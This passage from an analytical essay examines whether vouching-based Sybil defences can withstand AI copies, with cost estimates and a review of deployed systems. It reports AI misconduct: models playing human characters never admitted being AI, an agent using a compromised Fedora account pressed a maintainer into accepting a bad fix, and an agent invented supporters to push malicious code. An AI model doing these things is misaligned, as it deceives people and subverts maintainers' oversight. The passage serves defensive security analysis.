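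The cost of a vouch depends on how often these conversations lead to one. For three possible success rates, the table shows the cost per vouch and the cost of the 100,000 links that would let Sybil identities match honest people in number in a million-person network under SybilLimit.

| Share of conversations that end in a vouch | Price per vouch | Price of 100,000 vouches |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | $20 | $2 million |
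| 10% | $90 | $9 million |
| 1% | $900 | $90 million |

The first row uses the share of participants who installed the AI's app. That share is probably far too high for vouching, since people have less reason to hesitate over a harmless app than over a vouch. The other two shares are guesses.

People who never reply add little to the cost. If the agent reads 1,000 tokens and writes 30 for a first message, a hundred ignored messages cost about 35 cents. Accounts may cost more. Scammers told Gressel and colleagues that the identity documents they use to set up profiles cost $70 to $100 each. That adds at most $2 per friend if an account makes 50 friends, but up to $20 if the platform closes it after five. A platform can therefore make each link much more expensive by closing fake accounts quickly, even if it can't make people more cautious.

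Scam workers handle dozens of conversations at once. If each worker handles 30, human labour costs as much as the AI at about $39 per worker per day. An attacker who pays legal wages would spend much more. Even the lowest basic rate that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their human persuaders, £12 an hour, comes to £96 for an eight-hour day.

But many scam operations use forced labour. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in them, many of them victims of trafficking. In interviews from late 2024 into 2025, insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than paying for AI by the token. These criminals could therefore already win trust cheaply, but AI makes it affordable for attackers who have no such workforce. It also removes the need for a compound, which police can raid. Gressel's team expect more automation as AI prices fall.

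### What limits people's trust

An attacker also has to compete for people's time. In the WhatsApp study, each participant spent at least an hour and 45 minutes with each partner over the week, and nobody can do that with hundreds of strangers. But an attacker needs only about one link for every ten people. Even if everyone had room for just five close friends, copies would need to fill only 2% of those places.

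People may also become more suspicious as fakes multiply. DiResta describes growing scepticism towards messages from strangers. In the WhatsApp study, some participants wondered whether their partner was an AI, but simple excuses usually reassured them. One asked her partner directly and believed the reply that he was typing between work projects. Gressel and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 whether they were AIs, 100 times each, while the models were playing the same human character. No reply disclosed that it came from an AI.

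Suspicion can fall on honest people too. In the simulated social network, 51% of participants who saw the bot said they felt they were dealing with bots, as did 22% of those in the version without one. If people respond to fakes by refusing to vouch for strangers, honest newcomers will also struggle to get in.

An in-person meeting is harder to fake than an online conversation. Every experiment described above used only text, but video calls no longer prove who someone is either. Scam workers said that they routinely use face-swapping software on short calls. DiResta says an employee of the engineering company Arup sent criminals about $25.5 million after a video meeting in which his colleagues were all deepfakes.

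An AI could hire someone to attend a meeting on its behalf. DiResta notes that AI agents already recruit people for tasks in the physical world through the service RentAHuman. But a hired person can attend only one meeting at a time, so the attacker again has to pay for human hours. Two hours at £12 cost more than the whole week of messages in the estimate above. Hiring the same person to play several copies would also be risky if the people they met knew one another.

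People are more guarded when they know their partner is an AI. In the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, students who thought they were talking to an AI rated their closeness at 3.72 on average, compared with 4.17 for those who thought their partner was human. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a study in which 3,552 people playing economic games trusted and cooperated less when they knew the other player was a language model. *When Trust Collides* (2025) found that people playing a similar game were more willing to restore trust in an AI if they had been told it was human.

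The effect varies with the kind of influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A rule that AIs must identify themselves also affects only those that follow it, and an attacker's copies would have good reason to lie. DiResta recalls an agent that joined a group chat through its owner's WhatsApp account and admitted to being a bot when someone asked. The moderator removed it and made the chat humans-only.

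Honest people also have a reason to hide their use of AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations lost trust by disclosing that they had used AI. Someone whose AI assistant writes to friends for them may therefore prefer not to mention it, so secrecy is a less reliable sign of an attack.

### Knowingly befriending an AI

Disclosure offers little protection if people are happy to befriend an AI. In Kleinert's experiment, closeness rose by about one point during the conversation even when students knew that their partner was an AI. Surveys suggest that many people already use AI for company:

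- In a survey of 2,028 British adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.
- Among Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married, 15% regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner, according to a survey cited in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026).
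- In a British survey cited in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with an AI felt like talking to a friend.

The results depend heavily on the question. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) reports that 72% of American adolescents have used an AI companion at least once, but only 16% use chatbots for casual conversation. The first figure includes adolescents who tried a companion only once, which is very different from having an AI friend.

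Some of these attachments are strong, though. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which active users of Replika, a companion app, rated their AI as closer and more supportive than a close friend. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), Namvarpour, Chang and Razi analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of AI companions and found that knowing the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or a sense of obligation. Someone who feels this way might well vouch for their companion if it asked.

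These surveys don't show how many people would vouch for an AI, but a small share of the population could be enough. If 4% of a million-person network were as attached to AI as the daily users in the British survey may be, those 40,000 people could create 100,000 attack edges by vouching for an average of 2.5 copies each.

A user who vouches that their AI companion is human is lying, but one who vouches that they trust it may be telling the truth. They may also believe that it is distinct from other users' companions because it has its own name and remembers their conversations, even if thousands of those companions run on the same model. If all these users vouched for their companions, they could create thousands of attack edges without anyone being deceived or planning an attack.

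## Can copies build trust histories?

Many systems reward a long record of good conduct, partly because it takes a human attacker a lot of time to build one. They do this even though Yu and colleagues warn that an identity can behave well at first and attack later.

Suppose a convincing record takes two hours of work a week for two years. One person working 40 hours a week can maintain 20 records at once, so building 1,000 would take that person 100 years. Fifty people could finish in two years if none of them quit or revealed the scheme. A thousand copies could also build 1,000 records in two years, and a million copies could build a million.

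Running more copies doesn't make an account age faster, so a minimum account age still forces an attacker to plan ahead. Counting completed jobs or good ratings gives less protection, because many copies can work behind one account. A thousand copies can do in a day what would take one copy almost three years.

The copies would still cost money to run. At the $9 a week estimated earlier for daily conversation with one person, a two-year record costs $936, and a thousand such records cost $936,000. Copies that do paid work during those two years could earn some of this back.

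*Tempting the Agent* (2026) asks when reputation alone can restrain an AI agent whose operator can abandon one identity and create another. An agent that betrays its customers can keep some of what they entrusted to it, but it loses its record and has to rebuild. If *V* is the value it can take, *F* the future profit it gives up and *C* the cost of a new record, betrayal pays when

*V* > *F* + *C*.

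If *F* is $1,000 and *C* is $936, an agent that can take more than $1,936 gains by cheating. An attacker with many good records may lose less future profit, because its other identities can take over some of the business. It can also keep producing replacements. If it starts ten records every week, ten will reach the age of two each week from the end of the second year, which takes about 1,040 copies at any one time.

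### Records in open-source software

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, often give more access to people who have contributed well. XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression tools. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads XZ Utils code. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how someone using the name Jia Tan gained control of the project.

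Tan sent a harmless change in October 2021 and then contributed useful work. Between April and June 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about slow progress and pressed Lasse Collin, the volunteer in charge, to hand the project over to someone else. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. By the end of June he described Tan as practically a co-maintainer, and by December Tan could change the code directly.

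Tan waited almost 14 more months before adding a hidden backdoor in February 2024 that let the attacker run commands on affected machines without logging in. Andres Freund, a software developer, discovered the backdoor, and it became public five weeks after Tan added it.

Tan had a long record, but the supporters had almost none. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox thinks they were probably fakes created to put pressure on Collin. Anyone who had checked their backgrounds at the time might have become suspicious. If the supporters had been AI copies, they could have had two-year records too, because each could have contributed to other projects while Tan worked on this one.

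An AI agent calling itself Kai Gritun built a record much faster in February 2026. In two weeks it sent 103 pull requests, or proposed code changes, to 95 repositories, and some projects accepted them. It also emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains a database called PouchDB, to offer help. The agent said it was an AI and cited its accepted changes to another project, OpenClaw, as a qualification. Socket, the security company where Lawson works, warned that such activity could prepare the way for attacks on important software, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026).

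At that rate, an agent could send more than 3,000 pull requests in the 14 months Tan took to gain direct access. But Kai Gritun sent only about one pull request to each repository. Tan gained access by working closely with one overstretched maintainer, Collin, and many small contributions elsewhere might not have persuaded him. Kai Gritun was also open about being an AI, so there is little reason to think it was preparing an attack.

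An attacker can also steal a record instead of building one. In May 2026, an AI agent was active under the name of a contributor to the Linux version Fedora, who said his credentials had been compromised. It's FOSS, a Linux news site, reports that the agent proposed an incorrect fix to Fedora's installer and kept answering a maintainer's objections until the maintainer gave in. The team later reversed the change, but two related changes had already gone out in a release.

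The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI agent invented supporters to press for the approval of malicious code in an open-source project, but a human maintainer refused. The institute cautions that its test conditions partly enabled this behaviour and that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

### Attacks that unfold over time

SybilLimit's theorem limits how many Sybil identities an honest participant accepts at once. *Exploiting Temporal Dynamics in Sybil Defenses* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2015) examined what an attacker could do over a longer period without having more attack edges at once.

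Malory can delete a Sybil identity and register a new one in its place. If she has ten attack edges and each lets in ten identities, she has 100 at a time. If she replaces them all every day, she can cast 700 votes in a week-long poll that checks identities only when they vote. Banning identities that misbehave hardly affects her, since she was going to discard them anyway.

Requiring a two-year record would stop Malory from voting with day-old identities. Copies could get round this by building records in advance, but the attacker who starts ten records a week would gain only ten voters a week, compared with 100 a day without the rule.

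Re-registration also defeats SybilLimit's balance condition, which stops Alice from accepting more than about four times the average number of identities through any one tail. Alice's counts don't fall when an identity disappears, so Malory can register an identity at an honest tail, get Alice to accept it, then replace it with another at the same tail and repeat. This raises the average, which lets more Sybil identities in through the tails that have escaped into the Sybil region.

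This feedback quickly dies out without re-registration. If re-registration is possible, the counts can rise forever once Malory can keep using about a quarter of Alice's tails. A quarter of the tails with four times the average count account for the whole average, so filling them to the limit always raises the limit again.

Liu and colleagues estimate that the attack needs on the order of *n*/(*w* × *r*) attack edges, where *n* is the number of honest people, *w* the route length and *r* the number of routes. For the million-person network, this formula gives 10, ignoring constant factors, and the one-quarter condition gives about 60. Both are far below the roughly 100,000 needed for parity in the static simulation.

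Liu's team tested the attack on a Facebook network of 46,952 people. They made ten randomly chosen accounts malicious, which created 80 attack edges. The counts on the verifier's tails rose with each round of new identities, and so did the number of Sybil identities that could get in at once.

An attacker can also replace its friends. In Liu's model, an attacker with a weekly budget of *R* dollars, who needs *E* dollars a week to keep up each friendship, can have

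*g* = *R* / *E*

attack edges at a time. With $9,000 a week and a cost of $9 per friendship, that is 1,000. If the attacker drops a quarter of its friends every week and makes the same number of new ones, it will have befriended 13,750 people by the end of a year. If their vouches remain valid after the friendships end, *g* is 13,750 instead of 1,000.

Persea, a system for storing data across many computers, has a similar weakness. A member who invites someone gives them part of the system's address space and can't take it back if the two stop trusting each other. In a simulation with 2,000 attack edges at any one time, the attacker controlled more and more addresses, and honest users' searches failed more often.

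Moving attack edges can also help an attacker avoid detection. In a test of SybilInfer with 1,000 honest people, 1,000 Sybil identities and 100 attack edges, the attacker kept the edges that escaped detection and replaced the rest. Over ten rounds, the Sybil identities moved closer to the trusted participant, and SybilInfer made more mistakes.

Penalties for bad conduct can also hurt honest people. SumUp penalizes links that carry bad votes, including links between honest people. An attacker who keeps sending such votes through new identities can get a chosen person's links penalized until that person can no longer vote.

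Liu's team suggest that SybilLimit process new registrations only at fixed intervals. This change would slow an attacker who keeps replacing identities, but honest newcomers would also have to wait. The researchers say it would not stop the attacks.

### Who keeps the record after copying?

In the examples so far, each copy builds its own record. An attacker could instead build one good record and then duplicate the agent that earned it. Suppose an agent called Ada has earned 100 reputation points over two years, and its operator duplicates it. The system then needs a rule for what happens to Ada's record.

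| Rule | Ada's points | Duplicate's points | How an attacker could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inherit | 100 | 100 | Earn one good record and multiply it |
| One inherits | 100 | 0 | Run a different model under the old record |
| Split | 50 | 50 | Risk only part of the record in a betrayal |
| Both restart | 0 | 0 | Escape a bad record or erase a rival's good one |

A record is evidence of how an agent behaves, and an exact duplicate begins with the same abilities and dispositions, so there is a reasonable case for letting the duplicate inherit the record. But a record also deters misbehavior by giving an agent something to lose, and inheritance weakens that deterrent. If Ada's operator makes 999 duplicates and each inherits all 100 points, the operator can sacrifice one record and still have 999. The duplicates also start with two-year-old records, so a minimum age no longer slows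 the attacker down.

If vouches carry over too, the 50 people who vouched for Ada could each be connected to a thousand agents, creating 50,000 attack edges. SybilGuard would avoid this as long as the copies used Ada's existing secret keys, because they would then share her edges.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) would let only one authorised successor continue as the original agent, even if other copies have identical memories. This prevents many copies from each using the same trust record. But the proposal also lets an agent keep its identity when its operator replaces the underlying model. An operator could therefore build a record with a careful model and then use that record to win trust for a reckless one.

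*ARMS* (2025), a proposal for scoring open-source contributors, would help by identifying the model family, the version, the software around it and the operator separately. The system could then detect that Ada had changed models and determine how much of the old record still applied.

Splitting treats reputation as a fixed quantity. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) applies this idea to agents' permission to act, where "copying a predecessor does not copy its allocation." If reputation worked this way, ten copies of Ada could have ten points each. The operator would gain no extra influence in a vote weighted by points. But if any agent with ten points may store other people's backups, the operator now has ten agents that qualify, and loses only ten points if one of them betrays someone. It is also unclear how to split a record's age, since two copies of a two-year-old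 agent have not each existed for one year.

If both copies restart their trust histories, an agent with a bad record can erase it by duplicating itself. An attacker could also erase an honest agent's good record by stealing and running a copy of that agent. A system could restart only the duplicate's history, but that is the same as letting one copy inherit the history, except that the duplicate would still escape any bad record.

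*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) describes a rule under which a duplicate becomes a successor that takes on the original's standing commitments but doesn't receive its account balance or later history. Applied to reputation, this could mean that debts and bans follow every copy while good records stay with the original. An operator could then neither multiply an agent's reputation nor escape its obligations by copying it. The paper's demonstration doesn't test how well the rule works when a copy fails at a task, because every task in it succeeds.

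The same paper describes a market in which copying creates no new participant. The original owner licenses the copied skill, and a temporary worker with no account of its own does each job. Ada's copies could likewise all share one reputation record. A betrayal by any copy would then damage the whole record, so the operator couldn't risk only a small part of it. But an enemy who took control of one copy could ruin the reputation of all the others.

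All of these rules require the system to identify copies. A dishonest operator can give a duplicate a new name and hide the connection, for instance to escape a ban. If the operator starts 1,000 copies under separate names before any of them has a record, there is no record to inherit or split, and the copies can build their own in parallel.

*ARMS* points to fingerprinting techniques that can help identify which model produced a contribution. These might show that all 1,000 identities use the same model, but thousands of unrelated people may use that model too. To treat the copies as one participant, the system would also need to establish that they have the same operator.

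## Would vouching systems in use today keep copies out?

Several systems already use vouches to decide whose code a project will look at, who gets a share of a new currency or whose encryption key is genuine. They differ in what a vouch means, how many a newcomer needs, who may give them and what happens to people who vouch carelessly. These details determine how hard it would be for copies to get in.

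### Vouch

Mitchell Hashimoto, who co-founded the software company HashiCorp, released a tool called Vouch in February 2026. Willison (2026) explains in *Vouch* that AI had made it so easy to contribute to open-source projects that maintainers were flooded with worthless pull requests. A project that uses the tool can automatically close any pull request from someone its maintainers haven't vouched for.

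In Mitchell Hashimoto's Vouch system for open-source projects, a vouch means only that someone may submit work, not that they are human or have only one account. One vouch is enough, and only people with write access to the project can give it, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. On Hashimoto's own projects, people can get one by introducing themselves and describing how they would like to contribute. Maintainers can "denounce" anyone who abuses the system, which blocks that person. Each project decides whether to hold responsible the maintainer who vouched for them.

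Copies can't get in by vouching for one another, because vouched contributors can't vouch for anyone else. But each copy can write its own introduction. At the token prices used earlier, a model can read 2,000 tokens and write a 300-token introduction for about a cent, so a thousand introductions would cost about $10. Maintainers would have to read them all, and denouncing one copy wouldn't block the other 999.

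Projects can also share their lists, so that a contributor doesn't need a new vouch for each one. A copy then has to convince only the least careful project. Suppose 20 projects accept one another's lists, and each has a 5% chance of vouching for a particular copy. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one lets it in is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

A copy that gets a vouch still can't change the project's code, because a reviewer has to accept each contribution. Hashimoto wanted to stop people from submitting code with no effort, and a short introduction may be enough for that. A thousand vouched copies could each submit code, but none would get a vote. The danger is greater if one of them earns write access through a long record of good work, as Jia Tan did at XZ Utils, because it could then vouch for all the others.

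### Proof of Humanity

Proof of Humanity, which launched on the Ethereum blockchain in 2021, is a public register meant to list each person only once. Under the original rules, applicants uploaded a photograph and a video of themselves, paid a refundable deposit and found one registered person to vouch for them. The voucher asserted that the applicant was a real person who wasn't already on the register.

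Anyone then had a few days to challenge the application, and paid jurors settled disputes. A successful challenger received money from the applicant's deposit. If the jurors decided that the applicant didn't exist or had already registered, anyone who had vouched for the applicant was removed from the register.

This penalty gives a human a good reason not to vouch for strangers. It is less of a deterrent to copies that vouch for one another, because an attacker can treat the loss of a copy as a business expense. Suppose challengers catch each fake applicant with probability *d*. An attempt adds one copy with probability 1 − *d* and loses the copy that vouched with probability *d*, so the average change is

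(1 − *d*) − *d* = 1 − 2*d*.

The number of copies therefore keeps growing unless challengers catch at least half of them. If the deposit is $200 (an invented figure) and challengers catch 10% of fakes, each attempt loses $20 in deposits and adds 0.8 copies on average, so each added copy costs $25. If they catch 40%, each added copy costs $400. The human who vouched for the first copy is safe as long as challengers catch only later copies, because the penalty reaches only whoever vouched directly for the copy that was caught.

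The register's protection therefore depends mostly on the video. Each copy needs a face that doesn't appear elsewhere on the register, and challengers can compare the public videos. AI-generated video makes this check less reliable, and an attacker can also get around it by paying people to register and hand over their accounts. These accounts pass every test because the person in each video is real and has registered only once. Registered people received regular payments in a digital token, so accounts had a resale value from the start.

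### PGP

A PGP signature on someone's public key asserts that the key belongs to the person named on it. In 2011, after attackers broke into kernel.org, the site that hosts the Linux kernel's code, developers discussed how to rebuild their web of trust. One of them, who signs as tglx (2011), insisted that a signature from Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, would show only who was using a key and was not "a free ticket for a k.org account".

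A signature also doesn't show that the person has no other keys. PGP users may have as many as they like, which is harmless when the aim is to send someone an encrypted message. Having several keys becomes a problem only if a system treats each signed key as a separate participant.

Each PGP user decides whose signatures to rely on. By default, GnuPG, a widely used free version of PGP, accepts a key signed by one person the user fully trusts to check identities, or by three people the user trusts somewhat. The software follows chains of no more than five signatures.

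Copies can sign one another's keys thousands of times, but Alice's software will ignore these signatures unless she has marked the copies as reliable signers. She can also mark a careless signer as untrustworthy, a setting that a contributor to *kernel.org status* (2011) recommended. The setting affects only her own computer, so other people who trust the careless signer will still accept that signer's signatures.

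The same discussion shows how little a signature may prove. Frank Eigler pointed out that he couldn't tell from one how carefully the signer had checked, so he thought reliable identity went only one step deep. A later message in *kernel.org status* quotes Jon Masters, who had stopped going to key-signing parties because he found them "mostly a show". There, people check each other's identity documents and key fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the keys. The message adds that some people check a fingerprint at the party, download the key later and sign it without checking the fingerprint again.

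Windley, who writes about digital identity, describes a typical key-signing party as about a dozen people squinting at one another's driving licences. An AI copy can't attend, but it could hire someone to go with a convincing document. If everyone signed, the copy would gain about a dozen attack edges in one evening, though all of them would belong to that one copy.

### The Linux kernel's keyring

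The kernel project has stricter rules than PGP itself. To join its web of trust, a developer needs signatures from two other kernel developers, according to *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, a progress report from LF Decentralized Trust, the Linux Foundation's digital identity group. A chain of at most five signatures must also connect the developer's key to Torvalds's, which makes his key the seed.

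Konstantin Ryabitsev, who runs the kernel's IT systems, keeps the keys in a separate repository. His *Distributing kernel developer PGP keys via pgpkeys.git* (2019) explains that the public servers developers had used to exchange keys were no longer reliable, partly because of a "signature poisoning" attack. Those servers let anyone add a signature to anyone's key, and attackers had added tens of thousands of worthless signatures to the keys of well-known users. The keys became so large that the software struggled to load them.

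Limiting the length of a chain of signatures doesn't limit how many copies can join the keyring. Suppose two copies get in three steps from Torvalds. No rule limits how many keys a developer may sign, so they could both sign the keys of a million other copies, giving each one the two signatures it needs at four steps. Those copies could then bring in more at five steps.

Ryabitsev adds keys by hand, so he would notice a million of them, or even a hundred with the same two signatures. *Kernel developers PGP keys*, a public mirror of the repository, shows that he added three developers' keys within a few days in May 2026. At that rate, he can look at each newcomer. An attacker would have to introduce copies slowly and give them different signers and a history of useful work.

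Requiring two signatures would not work for everyone who contributes to Linux. Nearly 800 people contributed for the first time while developers were preparing version 7.3, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). If all of them had needed two signatures, developers would have had to check and sign keys almost 1,600 times in a few months. The keyring therefore covers a smaller group, who use their keys to sign the collections of changes they send to Torvalds.

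Honest developers can also lose their place in the graph as signatures age. Kleine-König notes in *The PGP Web of Trust in the kernel and SHA-1* that many older signatures depend on SHA-1, a hash function that GnuPG no longer treats as secure. He has since begun stripping these signatures from keys in the repository. Each removal deletes an edge between two people who probably did know each other, and they may have to meet again to replace it. Kleine-König invited developers to a key-signing session at a conference in Nice in 2025.

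### Ğ1

The Ğ1 (pronounced "June") is a digital currency that began in France in 2017 and runs on software called Duniter. It creates new money every day and shares it equally among its members, so anyone with two member accounts gets paid twice. Members vouch for a newcomer by issuing certifications, in which they declare that they know the newcomer well and that the newcomer has no other member account.

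Under the rules at launch, a newcomer needs five certifications. A member can issue one every five days and have up to 100 active at a time. Certifications expire after two years, but members can't withdraw them, and the software doesn't punish people who certify a fake.

The Ğ1 also has a distance rule, but it measures distance from a group of "referent members" rather than from one seed person. Referent members have each given and received a minimum number of certifications. The minimum is the fifth root of the number of members, rounded up, so it is six when there are 7,776 members. At least 80% of the referent members must be connected to the newcomer by a chain of at most five certifications.

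Suppose 80% of referent members can reach Alice in three steps, and Alice certifies a copy. The copy is four steps away from them, and any copy it certifies is five steps away, which the distance rule still allows. One short path satisfies the rule, so these copies can get their other four certifications from anyone in the group. Once the attacker has enough copies inside to supply those four, each attack edge can let in one copy and another 100 that it certifies.

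If Alice is only two steps away, there is room for a third layer, and the total becomes

1 + 100 + 100² = 10,101.

SybilLimit, by comparison, let in about ten. With the five-day wait, a copy needs about 500 days to issue 100 certifications, so filling all three layers would take almost three years, though copies could maintain their accounts in parallel.

Copies could also use the distance rule to keep honest people out. They can become referent members by certifying one another. If they make up more than 20% of the referent members and never certify anyone else, no honest newcomer can be close enough to the required 80% of them. With 4,000 honest referent members, this would take just over 1,000 copies.

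### BrightID

BrightID is a phone app in which people connect by scanning codes on each other's screens. They also record how well they know each other, such as whether they have just met or are old acquaintances, and can mark a connection as suspicious. Each service that uses BrightID chooses what evidence of uniqueness to ask for, so BrightID sets no fixed number of vouches.

One verification method was a group video call with a host. A copy would need a believable face and voice for a few minutes, and scam workers already use face-swapping software on calls of that length. In another method, called Aura, experienced volunteers judge whether people have more than one account. To pass, copies would have to win over either the volunteers or the people whose opinions the volunteers rely on.

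BrightID's developers also experimented with versions of SybilRank, the random-walk method used at Tuenti. Under this method, copies would need connections to many honest users. Scanning a code takes seconds and can happen during a video call, so these connections are much easier to make than the friendships SybilLimit's designers had in mind. A service could count only connections between people who say they know each other well, but that would exclude many honest newcomers.

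### The First Person Project

In October 2024, Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, asked for a new way to protect open-source projects, starting with the Linux kernel, from attacks like the one on XZ Utils. LF Decentralized Trust sees two problems with the kernel's current web of trust. It works only if everyone can see who has signed whose key, and it takes too much manual work for most other projects to copy.

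The proposed replacement, the First Person Project, uses verifiable relationship credentials. These are signed digital statements that people keep on their own devices and show to others when they choose. Alice could give Bob one that records when and where they met, what they talked about and how long the credential remains valid. Windley explains that Alice vouches only for knowing Bob in a particular capacity at a particular time.

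This is a weaker claim than a Ğ1 certifier makes. If Alice meets two copies under different names, she can truthfully give each a credential, because she knows both and isn't claiming that they are different people.

A second kind of credential is supposed to establish that. A community such as the kernel project issues membership credentials, which count as personhood credentials only if the community gives each person at most one. Affinidi, a company building the system, says contributors would first prove who they are through a recognised issuer, such as an employer, a government or the Linux Foundation. Maintainers would also vouch for them.

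Copies would therefore mainly have to get past the issuer, and some issuers are easier to fool than others. The abstract of *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026) mentions the "North Korean developer" problem, in which companies unknowingly hire North Koreans who work remotely under false identities. An employer that has made this mistake would issue a valid credential for someone who doesn't exist. An attacker might also set up a company and certify copies as staff, unless the kernel project checked which employers it could trust.

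Some of the project's partners hope relationships could eventually replace the issuer. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, which has worked on the credentials with the Linux Foundation, launched a digital wallet for them in April 2026. The lab's principal engineer, Brendan Miller, suggested that a couple of verified social media accounts and several relationships might be enough to prove personhood, according to Biometric Update's *Harvard, Linux Foundation launch open-source wallet for selective data sharing*, which calls the idea a hypothesis. If the relationships could be with anyone, this would be a counting rule, and copies could satisfy it by opening the accounts and forming relationships with one another.

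The privacy features would also make a graph defence harder to use. Two people who connect create a new pair of identifiers for that relationship, so outsiders can't tell which relationships belong to the same person. This keeps outsiders from mapping honest people's contacts, but it also hides how few relationships link a group of copies to everyone else.

Windley describes a partial solution in which Alice uses one consistent identifier within a community. When Bob shows Carol his credential from Alice, Carol can tell it came from the Alice she already knows. But Carol learns only that Bob is two steps from her. If Alice is careless, a thousand copies could show Carol the same kind of credential.

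Software agents handle users' credentials, and LF Decentralized Trust allows for these agents to be AI. If people let such an agent decide whom to vouch for, an attacker's copies would have to persuade only the agent.

About 200 people tried out the technology at a conference in February 2026. In one day, they made over 650 connections with one another, or about 6.5 each, and over 250 with AI agents that represented companies and other organisations. Nobody was deceived, and connecting with an agent doesn't mean vouching that it is human. But if an attacker had run those agents and the system had treated all connections alike, there would have been about 1.25 attack edges per person. In large networks, SybilLimit reached parity with about one attack edge for every ten people.

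By then, at least one senior kernel developer supported the project. Greg Kroah-Hartman took part in a session later that week on replacing the old web of trust (LF Decentralized Trust, *LF Member Summit 2026*, 2026). LF Decentralized Trust aimed to have a version for the kernel ready for maintainers to review at their summit in Prague on 8 October 2026.

Reed and colleagues' talk was scheduled for the day before at the Linux Plumbers Conference, also in Prague. In their abstract, they promise to demonstrate a complete system that is "ready to be adopted by kernel.org". That is the proposers' own judgement, and the kernel's developers decide whether to adopt the system.

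Linux Stans reports that maintainers at the summit agreed to stop requiring contributors to label patches written with AI help. Only about 10% of the changes prepared for version 7.3 had carried the label, though one maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors now use language models. A rule that relies on people to admit when an AI did the work would therefore do little to help the project tell whether a person or an AI is asking for a vouch. Torvalds also said it was time to make contributing harder for newcomers. Stricter vouching would make it harder for honest newcomers as well as for copies.

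### Which ability defeats which rule?

The First Person Project has no row in the table below because each community would choose its own rule. A long trust history helps copies under every rule, since people vouch more readily for someone with a good record.

| Type of rule | Examples | What copies would have to do | Ability that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a maintainer | Vouch | Convince one maintainer for each copy | Winning over humans, or a trust history that earns one copy write access |
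| Counting vouches | Proof of Humanity, if fakes pass the video check | Get one copy in, then have copies admit one another | Mutual vouching |
| Distance from a seed or core group | Kernel keyring, Ğ1 | Win over a few well-placed members, then fill the remaining steps with copies | Befriending humans, followed by mutual vouching |
| Flow or random walk | Advogato, SybilLimit, BrightID's experiments with SybilRank | Make many separate links to honest people | Befriending humans at scale |

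## Which changes could make vouching withstand copies?

SybilLimit and similar schemes fail when copies can easily win trust from many humans. Designers who no longer want to assume that this is hard can choose from several changes, each relying on something else that should be difficult for copies, such as appearing in person or convincing a government that they are real people.

### Meeting in person

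A community could count a vouch only if the two people have met. An attacker running copies would then have to hire a human for each meeting. At £12 an hour, a two-hour meeting costs £24. The 100,000 links that bring SybilLimit to parity in a million-person network would therefore cost £2.4 million, even if every meeting led to a vouch.

The attacker wouldn't need many people, though. Someone who works 40 hours a week can attend 20 meetings in that time, or about 1,000 a year, and give a different name at each. A hundred people could make all 100,000 links in a year, as long as the people they met didn't exchange information about them.

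Checking faces might stop an attacker from using one hired person to stand in for several AI copies. Ľaš, Homoliak and Mariani (2026), in *De-SyRIS*, propose an identity system in which two people who connect verify each other's faces, while the system searches the trust graph for Sybil identities. To limit each hired person to one copy, the system would also need to compare each face with everyone else's. But the attacker may control the hired person's phone and could use it to send a computer-generated face. Ľaš and colleagues tested a prototype on simulated social graphs with 1,000 participants, which can't show how well the face check would resist this attack.

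A pseudonym party prevents one person from posing as several people, and it does so without checking faces. Bryan Ford, a computer scientist who helped devise the idea, compares it with other methods in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020). Everyone who wants a token gathers at the same time, at one of several places. The organisers close the doors, then give each person one token on the way out. Nobody has to show a document or know anyone else there. According to *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025), two digital currencies, PopCoin and Encointer, give out identifiers at physical gatherings.

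This comes close to meeting Douceur's conditions for telling strangers apart. He required tests that everyone takes simultaneously and participants with nearly equal resources, and everyone has exactly one body. (An AI has none, so a party would also exclude any AI that deserved a place.)

A party mostly replaces vouching rather than repairing it. Ford argues that "social trust solves the wrong problem" when the goal is to keep out Sybil identities. A PGP signature, for instance, doesn't show that the key's owner has no other keys.

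At a pseudonym party, each person the attacker hires brings in one Sybil identity, while each attack edge in SybilLimit lets in about ten. To match a million honest participants, the attacker would have to hire a million people for the same two hours, at a cost of £24 million, and do it again whenever the tokens expired. Corrupting the organisers would be much cheaper. If no honest person is watching at one of the sites, its organisers can report as many attendees as they like.

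An attacker can also buy tokens from people who would have attended anyway. Something similar happened at Idena, a blockchain network whose members proved they were human by taking tests at the same time. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) found in *Compressed to 0* that 23 entities controlled at least 40% of the accounts and the distribution of about 48% of the rewards by May 2022. They were less than 0.6% of the distinct entities in the network, and three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts.

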